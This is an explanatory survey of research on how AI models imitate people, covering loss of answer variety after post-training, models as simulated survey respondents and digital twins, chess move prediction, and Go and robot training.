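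Models don't simply choose the words that are most frequent in ordinary text. If they had drawn from their pooled answers in proportion to word frequency, the top answer would have averaged 12% of responses, but it averaged 63%. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but it made up only 4 of the 828 vegetables models named. Models could still be imitating people, who may mention potatoes more often than carrots but think of carrots first when asked for a vegetable.

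A model can give unusual answers without giving varied ones. Claude Fable 5 named gouda all eight times it was asked for a cheese, and mango all eight times it was asked for a fruit. Models that avoid the most common answer also tend to give the same alternative. Of the condiments named other than ketchup, 91% were mustard. Reasoning before answering usually makes models' answers more typical. Parikh could turn reasoning off in 25 models, and 22 of them gave less typical answers without it.

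### Before and after post-training

Base models usually produce more varied output than the assistants developers make from them. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four post-trained versions, each in two sizes. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the base model spread its answers fairly evenly, giving 7 slightly more often than other numbers. All the post-trained versions gave 7 much more often than the base model did, and one gave it most of the time.

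People also favor the number 7, so a model that chose it somewhat more often than chance might imitate people better, even though its numbers would be less random. Without human answers to the same prompt, we can't tell which model's answers were closer to people's.

Predictability is more clearly a disadvantage in games. West and Potts had models hide in a game of hide and seek with no human players. The seeker saw the probability the model gave each hiding place and searched the most likely one. A perfect player would choose at random and escape about 85% of the time. The larger base model escaped 76% of the time, and its four post-trained versions escaped 31% to 53% of the time. Of those four, the version that had only supervised fine-tuning did best.

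To find out at which stage of training a model's output loses variety, researchers need copies of the model from each stage, which few developers release. Karouzos and colleagues used three versions of Olmo 3 trained from the same base model. They collected 16 answers to each prompt in 15 kinds of task and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

| Version of Olmo 3 | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
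|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

The figures measure how much of the base model's variety remained. Nearly all of Think's loss happened during fine-tuning, when it learned from about 2.3 million worked answers by only two other AI models. Developers then trained the fine-tuned Think model on examples from a wider range of sources to make Instruct, which recovered some of the lost variety. They trained RL-Zero with RL directly from the base model, and it stayed almost as varied as the base model.

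Supervised fine-tuning is a form of imitation, so Think's largest loss of variety came from imitation rather than from rewards. The base model had learned from an enormous number of human writers, but Think then learned to write like two language models. A model that imitates such a narrow source well should produce less varied output.

This study has no human answers, so it measures the loss of variety only against the base model. Some of the base model's variety consisted of mistakes not worth keeping. Karouzos and colleagues checked how much of the loss remained when they counted only correct answers. The share was 83% for following detailed instructions and 38% for a set of short programming problems, so most of the variety lost on the programming problems was in wrong answers.

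The trade-off is clearest in stories. Sixteen stories by the base model contained the equivalent of 6.9 different ones, compared with about 2.6 for Think and Instruct. Another AI model, used as a judge, rated their stories better than the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. RL-Zero's stories were almost as varied as the base model's, but were rated better in only about half of comparisons.

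Parikh found a similar pattern with one-word answers. The larger Olmo base model gave the census's most common answer 23% of the time. The share rose to 54% after fine-tuning and ended at 57% after preference training and RL. Part of the rise came from the model learning to answer questions at all.

### Why rewards can narrow a model

When developers train a model with rewards, they often add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. It is based on the KL divergence, and a number called β sets its strength. If π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of giving answer y, and R(y) is the reward for that answer, the best possible model under these rules gives it a probability

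π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β).

Suppose a model starts out equally likely to tell two jokes, and a judge gives one a score of 1 and the other 0.9. With β = 0.1, a model that perfectly fulfils its training objective tells the first joke about 2.7 (e¹) times as often as the second. With β = 0.01, it tells the first about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as often. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) that developers may set β as low as 0.001. At that value, the model will almost never tell the second joke.

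Equal rewards don't solve the problem. If the starting model tells one joke nine times as often as another and both get a reward of 1, the formula keeps the ratio at nine to one for any value of β. RL can therefore exaggerate small differences in quality, but it doesn't make good answers more common just because an earlier stage made them rare.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that the penalty prevents mode collapse, in the sense that every answer the starting model could give keeps a probability above zero. The proof is correct, but a joke that the model tells only once in 22,000 times also meets that condition. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that the penalty only counteracts a pressure towards collapse that comes from maximising the average reward.

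The judge may also give different scores to answers that people consider equally good. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers. They found that the scores of reward models, which developers use as judges in training, matched human ratings less well when people thought the answers were about equally good. If a reward model accidentally scores one of two equally good jokes a tenth of a point higher, that difference can be enough for training to make the language model drop the other.

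All this describes the end point of training, which a real training run may not reach. RL-Zero kept 93% of its base model's variety, perhaps because its training stopped long before that point. But on a set of school maths problems, the RL stage of Instruct removed 37% of the base model's variety in one step. The effect of rewards evidently depends on the task and on what the model has already learned.

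### Preferences that a base model already has

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that the narrowing starts before post-training. They gave the Llama 3.1 base model the beginning of a metaphor about time to continue, and it compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same text, 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river. The base versions of Olmo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief instead, in 85% and 76% of their metaphors.

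In a second experiment, they fine-tuned the Llama base model on about a thousand examples, including 30 metaphors on topics they would not test. This made the model favour one comparison for each of time, nostalgia, doubt and language, although none of these comparisons appeared in the examples. They then added a single metaphor for each topic. When the added metaphor used the model's most common comparison, that comparison's share of answers rose to between 48% and 92%. When it used the sixth most common, the share reached only 1% to 12%. An example that compared time to a sandwich had no visible effect, and the model kept writing about rivers.

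Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can strengthen existing preferences but cannot introduce new ones. That conclusion is too strong, because the model did learn an implausible metaphor for time after being trained on it five to seven times. The result better supports the claim that introducing a new preference takes more examples than strengthening an existing one. The experiments also covered only five topics and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

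Parikh's evidence suggests that some of the models' favourite answers were already favoured by the base models, while others came from fine-tuning. The census compared the probabilities that base models gave to the most popular answers in each category, usually about six. The base models already ranked the eventual favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. But the larger Olmo base model never picked "serendipity" in 199 attempts, and after fine-tuning the word was the model's top choice, at 14%. Of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, 395 contained the word, in some cases because an imaginary tool for choosing random words kept returning it.

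*Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) describes fine-tuning as selecting among behaviors that the base model already has. A base model gives quite different ranges of answers depending on how the prompt begins. After fine-tuning, it gives answers from one of these ranges, however the prompt is worded.

But a model can prefer conventional answers without its variety having collapsed. People also think of oak first, though much less consistently than post-trained models do. And a base model that becomes conventional after "Sure! Happy to help." could be imitating correctly, because its training data may include many chatbot conversations, which often start that way and often go on to mention a river. Fortier and colleagues suggest something similar about Qwen3, which needed less prompting to converge.

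### Is imitation to blame?

Several research groups, using different models and measures, have found that post-training makes models' output less varied, so this result is fairly secure. In the open models whose training stages researchers can compare, fine-tuning often causes the largest single drop in variety. It is less certain that this holds for the leading commercial models, because their developers don't release the intermediate stages. It is even less certain how narrow base models' output is before post-training, because their answers change so much with the prompt.

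The loss function that trains models to imitate doesn't itself make their output less varied. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the collision probabilities of people and of a model can differ by at most the square root of the KL divergence from the people to the model. Training that brings this divergence close to zero must therefore also bring the model's variety close to people's. For example, if the divergence is 0.01, the collision probabilities differ by at most 0.1, so for the people who say "fine", "not bad" and "terrible", the model's effective number of answers would have to be between about 1.8 and 2.8.

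They also tested this on four small post-trained models. Three of the four repeated themselves too much on questions from three large opinion surveys, with typical collision ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. After fine-tuning on enough of the real answers, all four had typical ratios close to 1. On programming problems, the ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64, so some models were more varied than human programmers. Training on human programs moved the ratios towards 1, whether they started above or below it.

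The same kind of fine-tuning can thus make a model's output less varied or more varied, depending on whether the model learns from polished answers by one or two other models or from answers written by thousands of people. The evidence suggests that, at least for models of this size, the loss of variety comes more from the choice of examples than from imitation as a method.

### New phrases and creative ones

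Variety within a set of answers doesn't show whether any of them is original. Researchers have tried to measure originality by checking what share of a text's phrases appear nowhere in a large collection of existing writing.

In 2024, William Merrill, Noah Smith and Yanai Elazar reported that text from the Pythia models had fewer new phrases than human text when they counted phrases longer than four tokens, but more when they counted shorter ones. Ximing Lu and colleagues, also in 2024, scored texts by how little of them could be pieced together from text on the web. Professional authors scored 66% higher than models on average, and post-training reduced the models' scores by 30%.

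A phrase can be new because nobody has had any reason to write it, as is probably true of "The soup apologised to the ladder". In 2025, Arkadiy Saakyan and colleagues asked 26 expert writers to judge expressions in texts by people and by models. New phrases were more likely than familiar ones to be judged creative, but the writers judged only about 9% of the most novel quarter creative. Phrase novelty is therefore a poor test of whether a model writes well, though it is a reasonable way to check whether the model is copying its training data.

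West and Potts instead had people compare whole poems in pairs. The poems were four lines long and came from the larger Llama base model and two of its post-trained versions. On all four topics, people found a poem by the base model most original and one by a post-trained model most pleasant. Their overall preferences had a correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality, so training a model on such preferences will probably encourage pleasant poems more than original ones. The comparison was small and included no poems by people.

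### Getting more variety out of a model

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five new prompts for metaphors. Telling the model that it was a poet known for startling images more than tripled one measure of how widely the answers spread, from 13.8 to 44.8. Among answers that could be classified, the two strongest prompts also reduced the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance, and the share of answers with no clear idea roughly doubled. Schaeffer and colleagues did not measure whether the metaphors were any good.

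Asking for something unusual may only replace one common answer with another. When Parikh asked 44 models to name a fruit, they named 4 different ones. Asking for an unusual fruit raised this to 12, but 44% of the answers were durian.

Another approach is to ask the model for several answers at once, with a probability for each, and then draw one at random using those probabilities. A model that always tells the same joke when asked for one might include others in a list of five. How closely the draws match people's answers depends on how accurate the probabilities are, and a model that names oak 95% of the time when asked for a tree may give a poor estimate of how often people name it.

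West and Potts tested part of this idea in their random-number experiment by asking for ten numbers in a single reply, without probabilities. All the models spread their numbers more evenly, and three of the four larger post-trained versions were more even than the base model. But the post-trained versions avoided repeating a number, as people also tend to do. A truly random list of ten numbers from 0 to 10 usually contains about three repeats, but their lists most often had none.

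Developers can also protect variety during training. In *SED-SFT*, Chen, Liu and Meng (2026) changed the fine-tuning loss to encourage variety where several next tokens are reasonable. Their models' answers became more varied with little extra computation. After RL, the models also scored 2.06 and 1.20 points higher on average across eight maths tests than models with ordinary fine-tuning. The gain is plausible, because RL can only reward a solution that the model tries. The result doesn't show that the method would make stories more varied, or more like the ones people write.

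GX-Chen and colleagues instead change the rewards, giving a bonus to good answers that the starting model rarely produces. The bonus is just large enough to make all good answers equally likely after training. They report more variety with no loss of quality, both in language models and in models that design molecules.

An imitator should give each answer as often as people do, but this method makes all good answers equally likely. If "fine", "not bad" and "terrible" all counted as good replies, the model would say each of them a third of the time. That might suit someone who wanted ideas for a story, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know how people really answer, because the model would say "terrible" more than three times as often as people do.

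## Tests of models as stand-ins for particular people and populations

A model that nearly always names oak when asked to name a tree might answer differently if the prompt described a particular person and asked what that person would say. Social scientists and companies hope to use models this way, as cheap substitutes for survey respondents. A model can match people's average response, the spread of responses across a population, or each person's own choices, and it can match one of these without matching the others.

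Suppose ten residents of a town rate a plan for a new tram from 1 (terrible) to 5 (excellent), and two of them choose each rating. Three models predict the ratings. The flat model gives everyone a 3. The shuffled model produces the right number of each rating but assigns them to people at random. The timid model starts from each person's actual rating and moves it halfway towards 3.

| | Average | Standard deviation | Average error | Correlation with residents' ratings |
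|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 3 | 1.41 | – | – |
| Flat model | 3 | 0 | 1.2 | none |
| Shuffled model | 3 | 1.41 | about 1.6 | about 0 |
| Timid model | 3 | 0.71 | 0.6 | 1 |

All three models get the average right, but anyone who relied on the flat model would think the town had no strong feelings about the tram. Only the timid model would help the council decide whom to invite to a meeting of supporters.

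Researchers often turn the average error into an accuracy score by dividing it by the range of the scale, here 4, and subtracting this from 1. The flat model then scores 70%, the shuffled model 60% and the timid model 85%. The flat model beats the shuffled one although it gets the spread completely wrong, so an accuracy of 70% may mean only that a model keeps choosing the middle of the scale.

### Centaur and ten million choices

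In *Centaur* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues tried to build one model that predicts what people do in almost any psychology experiment. They collected 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments, wrote each experiment out as text, and fine-tuned a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to predict the choices. The training loss was computed only on what participants chose, not on the instructions they read, so this was behavioural cloning of people in laboratories.

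The researchers kept a tenth of the participants out of the training data. On these people's choices, Centaur had an average loss of 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. This means Centaur typically gave the choice a person made a probability of about 64%, while Llama gave it about 56% and the specialised models about 57%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

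Centaur also did well when the task changed. Its training data includes a game about spaceships that look for treasure, and it could predict people's choices in a version about magic carpets. It typically gave the choices people made in that version a probability of 60%, compared with 54% for a specialised model. In a gambling game with three options, the figures were 66% for Centaur and 38% for the specialised model. The training data had no games with exactly three options, but it had some with two and some with more than three, so this game was not very different from the games in training.

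The hardest of these tests used logic questions based on the American law school admission test, and the training data included no logical reasoning. Centaur gave people's answers a typical probability of 19%, against 15% for Llama. Questions on that test normally have five options. If the experiment kept that format, treating every option as equally likely would have given people's answers a probability of 20%, so fine-tuning may only have made Llama's wrong predictions less confident.

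In most of these tests, Centaur was given a participant's earlier choices before it predicted the next one. Someone who has pressed the left button five times in a row will probably press it again, so a model can score well partly by detecting habits. Binz and colleagues so also had Centaur play some experiments from start to finish, using its own earlier choices instead of a participant's. In one game, some people repeat whatever earned a reward last time, others work out how the game is built and plan ahead, and many combine the two. Centaur's runs included all of these types. This is good evidence that it can reproduce the spread of behavior in a population, but the researchers ran such simulations in only three kinds of experiment.

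Centaur's developers present it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) acknowledges that it predicts choices well but objects on theoretical grounds to treating this as a sign of human-like thinking. The objection is reasonable, because two systems can reach the same choices by different routes. Fine-tuning did make Centaur's internal activity better at predicting participants' brain scans, which is some evidence of human-like thinking, but many different mechanisms could produce such a correlation. A market researcher who wants a stand-in may not care which mechanism is at work.

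### How well people match themselves

People don't always give the same answer twice, because they misread questions, guess, or change their minds. A fair test of a model therefore compares its accuracy with how well people reproduce their own answers some weeks later. In *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), 2,058 Americans answered about 500 questions over three sessions, then answered 88 of them again two weeks later. Their second answers scored 82% against their first on the accuracy measure used in the tram example.

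Many researchers report a model's accuracy as a share of this retest score. That can make a model look better than it is, because even the flat model scores 70%, which is 85% of the 82% retest score. A more informative measure is how far a model gets from the score of an uninformed guess towards the retest score.

The retest score is also not a strict ceiling, because a model can exceed it by varying less than the person does. Suppose a woman answers a question yes 70% of the time and no 30% of the time, depending on her mood. Two of her answers match with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, but a model that always says yes matches her 70% of the time. A perfect imitator, which varied as she does, would match her only 58% of the time.

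### Agents built from interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, asking for their life stories and views on society. The participants also filled in surveys, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments, then repeated the outcome measures two weeks later. In the latest version of the study, the researchers gave each person's material to Claude Opus 5.5 and told it to answer as that person.

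| Outcome | Model knows demographics only | Model knows interview and survey | Person's own retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social attitudes, matching answers | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Personality traits, correlation | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Economic games, average error from 0 to 1 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

Always giving the sample's most common answer would have been right 59.3% of the time on social attitudes, so knowing someone's age, sex, race and politics hardly helped. With the interview and survey, the model got about two-thirds of the way from that baseline to people's own consistency. The researchers removed questions that largely repeated something in the interview or the rest of the survey. Even so, the interviews stated the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions, and the answers to about four in ten could be inferred from them, as when a full-time student probably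 has no supervisor at work.

Most of the benefit came from fairly little information. Given only the interviews, the model matched 69.4% of answers, and it still matched 67.1% after the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each transcript.

The model failed most clearly in the economic games. Even with a two-hour interview about each person's life, it did no better than predicting the average choice for everyone, which gave an error of 0.28. Inconsistent players don't explain this, because their choices on the two occasions had a correlation of 0.90. The model tended to choose what would earn the most money, whatever the person had said in the interview. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal people's values without showing how they act on them when money is at stake.

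More information did bring the spread of the model's answers closer to people's. The standard deviation of its answers to the attitude questions was 70% of people's with demographics alone and 87% with the interviews and surveys. The model still overstated how closely opinions follow political ideology. It also overestimated the effects in the five experiments by a median factor of 4.9, down from 8.2, so someone who used it to plan an experiment would recruit far too few people.

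The researchers also fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers to the same questions. It matched 75.2% of the attitudes of people it hadn't been trained on, and the spread of its answers was more realistic than that of Opus 5.5. Fine-tuning with demographics alone reached only 62.2%, so the higher score depended on having more information about each person as well as training on the questions. In the games, though, the model with the higher score gave the same answer for nearly everyone.

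### Digital twins on unfamiliar questions

A digital twin is a model that answers as one real person, based on that person's earlier answers. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) points out that every twin is incomplete, because no set of answers captures a whole person. It gives an accuracy of about 72% for twins of the Twin-2K-500 participants, which is 88% of the retest score.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same people back for 19 new studies on subjects from hiring by algorithm to luxury goods. They compared people's answers with their digital twins' on 164 outcomes. They also tested the model, GPT-4.1, with less information.

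| What the model knew about each person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| Nothing (same prompt for everyone) | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |

The 500 answers barely improved the model's accuracy. They did help it tell people apart, but the correlation was still weak, at 0.20. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and they were closer to the answers the model gave when it had no information about anyone than to those of their human counterparts. The twins resembled the timid model in the tram example, except that they were much worse at predicting who held which opinion.

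People's own inconsistency can't account for much of this. If a twin perfectly predicted each person's long-run average answer, its correlation with a single answer would be the square root of the retest correlation, which is the correlation between people's answers on two occasions. With a retest correlation of 0.5, the twin would reach 0.71. For it to reach only 0.20, the retest correlation would have to be 0.04, and people are almost certainly more consistent than that.

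The interview-based agents look much better, probably in large part because they faced more familiar questions. Someone's views on religion and family are a good guide to their other social attitudes, but a less reliable one to whether they will share a particular news article. The failure in the economic games fits this explanation. Opus 5.5 is also newer than GPT-4.1, but Peng and colleagues tried several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and their best correlation with any setting was 0.23. Twins built on Centaur did worse than those built on GPT-4.1, perhaps because Centaur has an older base model or because of the format of the questions.

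Some of the twins' apparent successes may come from text about psychology in the model's training data. People tend to keep the option already selected on a form, which psychologists call the default effect. The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic published experiment but none in a newly designed one. The model seems to have learned the result of the published experiment without learning the tendency behind it. A researcher who checked the twins only against well-known findings would trust them too much.

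### Simulated populations that bunch together

Measuring the spread of answers one question at a time can miss how answers to different questions are related. In a real population, some talkative people are anxious and others are calm, and some of each are untidy. A simulated population could have the right number of talkative, anxious and untidy people even if the same individuals had all three traits.

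Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, tested for this with a 44-question personality survey. They invented 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes such as age, country, hobbies and politics, and had eight models answer the survey as each one. They compared the answers with those of the 2,058 people in Twin-2K-500. They treated each set of 44 answers as a point in 44-dimensional space and measured the shape of the resulting cloud of points in three ways.

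- *Coverage* shows how much of the human cloud the personas reach. The researchers drew a bubble around each person, just big enough to include a few of that person's nearest neighbours, and counted the share of bubbles with at least one persona inside.
- *Uniformity* shows whether the personas bunch together. It compares the distance from a random spot to the nearest persona with the distance from one persona to the next. A score of 0.5 means that the points are scattered irregularly, and a score near 1 means that they form tight clumps with empty space between them.
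- *Complexity* estimates how many independent ways there are to differ from one's neighbours. If talkative people were always anxious and untidy to the same degree, the points would lie along a line and the score would be 1.

| | Coverage | Uniformity (higher is clumpier) | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
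| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 |

The simulated people from seven of the eight models clustered more tightly than real people did, mostly in a few groups near the centre of the human distribution, leaving the tails empty. Xiao and colleagues call this persona collapse. It differs from mode collapse on open prompts because the model receives over a thousand different descriptions and still produces only a few kinds of person. Adding personas increased coverage and complexity only slowly.

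MiniMax-M2-Her, a role-play model, had the opposite problem. Its personas were spread evenly and varied in more ways than real people do, but they were close to only 6% of those people. A researcher who measured variety without comparing the personas to real people would have ranked this model best.

Each persona had a low, neutral or high level of each personality trait, and the models that followed these levels most closely also exaggerated them. The gap between their high and low personas was more than six times the typical spread within each group, and almost fourteen times for Qwen3-32B. Xiao and colleagues note that researchers consider twice the spread a huge gap. That benchmark is too strict because it comes from comparing groups such as men and women, which overlap a lot. If we sorted people by a normally distributed trait and compared the top third with the bottom third, the gap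 would be about four times the spread, so the models still exaggerated, but by less than the benchmark suggests.

The invented personas were also not meant to resemble the Americans in the comparison, so even a perfect imitator's answers might have been distributed differently from theirs. This probably isn't the main reason for the difference, because Qwen3-32B's answers also formed separate clumps when the researchers gave it the profiles of the 2,058 real people. The study didn't include any leading commercial models or base models, so it can't show how widespread the problem is or whether post-training causes it.

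How much a model's answers varied also depended on the task. CoSER-Llama-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on characters from literature, chose the middle option 84% of the time on the personality survey, but on moral dilemmas it used the five options more evenly than any other model. When the models wrote self-introductions as their personas, they mentioned gender 89% of the time and social class only 23%, so a simulated town could look diverse while showing little of the difference between rich and poor.

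### Training on the whole range of answers

Fine-tuning on fictional characters made CoSER-Llama-8B's personalities less varied, while fine-tuning on real participants made Qwen3.5-27B's answers more varied. Researchers can also train a model directly on the share of people who gave each answer. If 54% of Americans call education a top priority and 34% call it important, the model learns to give those two answers the same probabilities. Skobelev and colleagues found that training on enough real answers could bring small models' variety close to people's. The improvement would be much more useful if it carried over to questions that nobody has asked yet.

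In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on about 70% of 1,506 opinion questions from the Pew Research Center and tested it on some of the rest. Jo measured how far answers would have to move along the scale, on average, to turn the model's distribution into the public's. This distance fell from 0.22 before training to 0.13 on the new questions, almost as low as the 0.12 on the training questions.

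Part of that gain could have come from spreading the model's probabilities more evenly across the answers. Jo checked this by adjusting the temperature, a setting that controls how even the probabilities are. The best single temperature reduced the distance only to 0.17, so the model had also learned something about which answers are popular.

Jo also trained separate models on eight topics, including religion, gender and the COVID-19 pandemic, and nearly all of them improved on questions about the other seven. Training on politics or the pandemic helped especially with questions about trust in institutions. But all the questions came from one polling organisation in one country, and Llama's training data may already have included reports of some of the results.

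Open-ended questions were much harder. In the game show *Family Feud*, contestants guess how 100 people answered questions such as "Besides books, name something people read". On new questions, the share of the model's answers that would have to change to match people's fell from about 74% before training to 67% after. On a fifth of those questions, the trained model still gave none of the 100 people's answers.

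Training on *Family Feud* had odd side effects. The model cut off about a third of its stories early, and it told a wider variety of jokes than before but consistently left out the punchlines. Jo therefore describes the effects of such training on other tasks as unpredictable. They may be less so in larger models, which can usually learn a narrow task without forgetting as much.

A model that has learned how a population answers still can't predict which person will give which answer. Even if its probabilities were perfect, it would be like the shuffled model in the tram example, which gives a pollster everything they need but can't serve as a twin of a particular person.

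### Predicting chess moves

Chess is unusually good for testing imitation. Every position has a known list of legal moves, websites store millions of games, and each player has a rating that measures their strength. Researchers can give a model a position and the player's rating, then check whether its top prediction is the move the player made.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a set of chess models, each trained on the games of players with similar ratings. The models predicted between 46% and 52% of human moves. No ordinary chess engine in the comparison did better than 46%, because engines are designed to find the best move and people often miss it. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the set with one model that adjusts to the ratings of both players.

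*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compared several models on 884,049 positions from online games. Maia predicted 51.6% of the players' moves, Maia-2 52.0%, another chess model called Allie 55.9% and the paper's own Maia-3 57.1%. The general language model GPT-3.5 scored 53.7%, ahead of both earlier Maia models. The test left out the opening moves, which are easy to memorise, and every position after a player's clock had dropped below 30 seconds.

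Excluding those hurried positions hid a weakness in models that don't account for the clock. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, trained two nearly identical models, only one of which received the players' remaining time as input. This input raised accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points overall, but by 2.5 points when players had less than 5% of their time left. In a sample of positions that hurried, people blundered on 11.6% of moves, the model with the time input on 11.4%, and the model without it on 9.5%.

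The model without the clock learned an average of relaxed and hurried play, so it played too badly when people had plenty of time and too well when they were in a hurry. The same problem arises when drivers brake for a traffic light that the camera doesn't show. It probably affects other simulations of people too, since few records of behaviour include how tired or rushed someone was. With a larger model, Dziwniel and Lu also beat Maia-3 on games from May 2026, by 56.8% to 55.5%.

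### Champions and other named players

Predicting what one particular player would do is much harder than predicting what a player of a given strength would do. Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, adapted Maia-2 to 16 champions, including Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov. Its average accuracy rose from 45.0% to 45.5%.

Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, studied chess players rated above 2500, far stronger than most people online. Telling the model who was playing reduced its loss by only about 0.4%. For players rated above 3000, who often find the same moves as a chess engine, showing the model an engine's analysis of the likely moves helped far more, raising accuracy in fast games from 60.1% to 66.1%. Carlson also cites earlier work in which training on one person's games added four or five percentage points, but only when there were at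 least 5,000 of them.

Yet other researchers have trained models to identify players from their games with high accuracy, so players do have individual styles. Both findings can be true if a style consists of many slight preferences. Suppose most players choose a quiet move half the time in one kind of position, and one player does so 55% of the time. Knowing this barely improves a guess about her next move. But over 1,000 such positions, she would make about 550 quiet moves instead of 500, and a gap that large would occur by chance only about once in a thousand times.

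Sogliuzzo and colleagues therefore also compared whole collections of moves. They placed each move on a map where similar moves lie close together, then measured how differently two collections were spread over it, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). As a kind of retest, they compared each champion's games with other games by the same champion. The average difference was 0.046, while the smallest difference between two champions was 0.101.

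The adapted Maia-2 differed from its champions by 0.141 on average. When the researchers had it look ahead before moving, the difference fell to 0.101, about the same as between the two most similar champions. But its accuracy on single moves fell from 45.5% to 26.3%. Like the shuffled model, it may have produced roughly the right mix of moves at the wrong moments. The researchers warn that looking ahead may also have smoothed out the differences between players, so the smaller difference isn't firm evidence that the model captured anyone's style.

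### The moves nobody could predict

Maia-3's top choice differs from the player's actual move 43% of the time, but not all of those misses are failures of imitation. Suppose players of a certain rating choose one move 57% of the time in the same position. Even if a model predicted the frequency of every move exactly, its top choice would match a player's move only 57% of the time.

Some of that variation comes from differences between players, which a model could predict if it had more information about each player. The rest comes from the same person choosing differently on different days, which would limit even a perfect model of that person. Models predict only slightly better when told who is playing, which suggests that stable differences between players account for only a modest part of the variation, at least of what current models can detect. Giving models the clock explains a little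 more. To measure what is left, researchers would have to show players the same positions again after they had forgotten them, as the survey researchers did with their questions, but none of these chess studies did.

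## Systems in use: how far imitation has carried them

A chess model such as Maia succeeds when it plays as people do, mistakes included. But most developers want a system to do a job well, whether or not a person would have done it that way. They often start with imitation and then let the system improve through practice and rewards, which makes it hard to tell how much of its ability came from people.

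### Go with and without human games

Go allows an unusually clean comparison, because DeepMind built strong programs both with and without training on human games. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016, first learned to predict moves from about 30 million positions in games between strong players. The network picked the human's move 57% of the time. DeepMind then had versions of this network play one another and rewarded them for winning. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the version trained only to imitate people.

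In AlphaGo, DeepMind kept the network trained to imitate human players, although a network trained on rewards was stronger. The program played better when it used the imitating network to choose which moves to examine as it looked ahead. Its developers thought this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while the stronger network concentrated on a single best one.

In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and learned only by playing itself. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. This network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

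Go programs therefore turned out not to need the shortcut of learning from human games. But a computer can simulate Go perfectly and always determine the winner, so a program can play millions of games quickly. Schools can't use trial and error on that scale to find out what works.

Training a program only on games against itself also leaves gaps. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported that they had trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, a superhuman Go program that had learned through self-play. The opponent won more than 97% of games, often by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. An amateur learned the trick and beat a top program in 14 of 15 games. KataGo's self-play games had apparently included too few such positions for it to learn how to handle them.

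### A robot that practises

Robots can't practise as easily as Go programs, so demonstrations are more useful for training them. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence described π\*0.6, a model that controls robot arms. People first operated the arms remotely to demonstrate tasks such as folding laundry and making espresso. The robot then practised, and a person took over when it was about to fail, which gave the model examples of how to recover from its own mistakes.

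A second model estimated how far each attempt was from success. The developers used these estimates to label every action as better or worse than expected, trained the robot on all of them, and then had it produce the better kind. Much of this training was still imitation, but the robot now also imitated its own best actions.

On some of the hardest tasks, practice more than doubled the number of tasks the robot completed per hour and roughly halved its failure rate. The robot evidently also learned to work faster, because fewer failures can't explain the whole increase in completed tasks. If failures fell from 20% to 10%, for example, successes per attempt would rise by only an eighth, so the robot would also have to work about 1.8 times as fast to complete twice as many tasks per hour.

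### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

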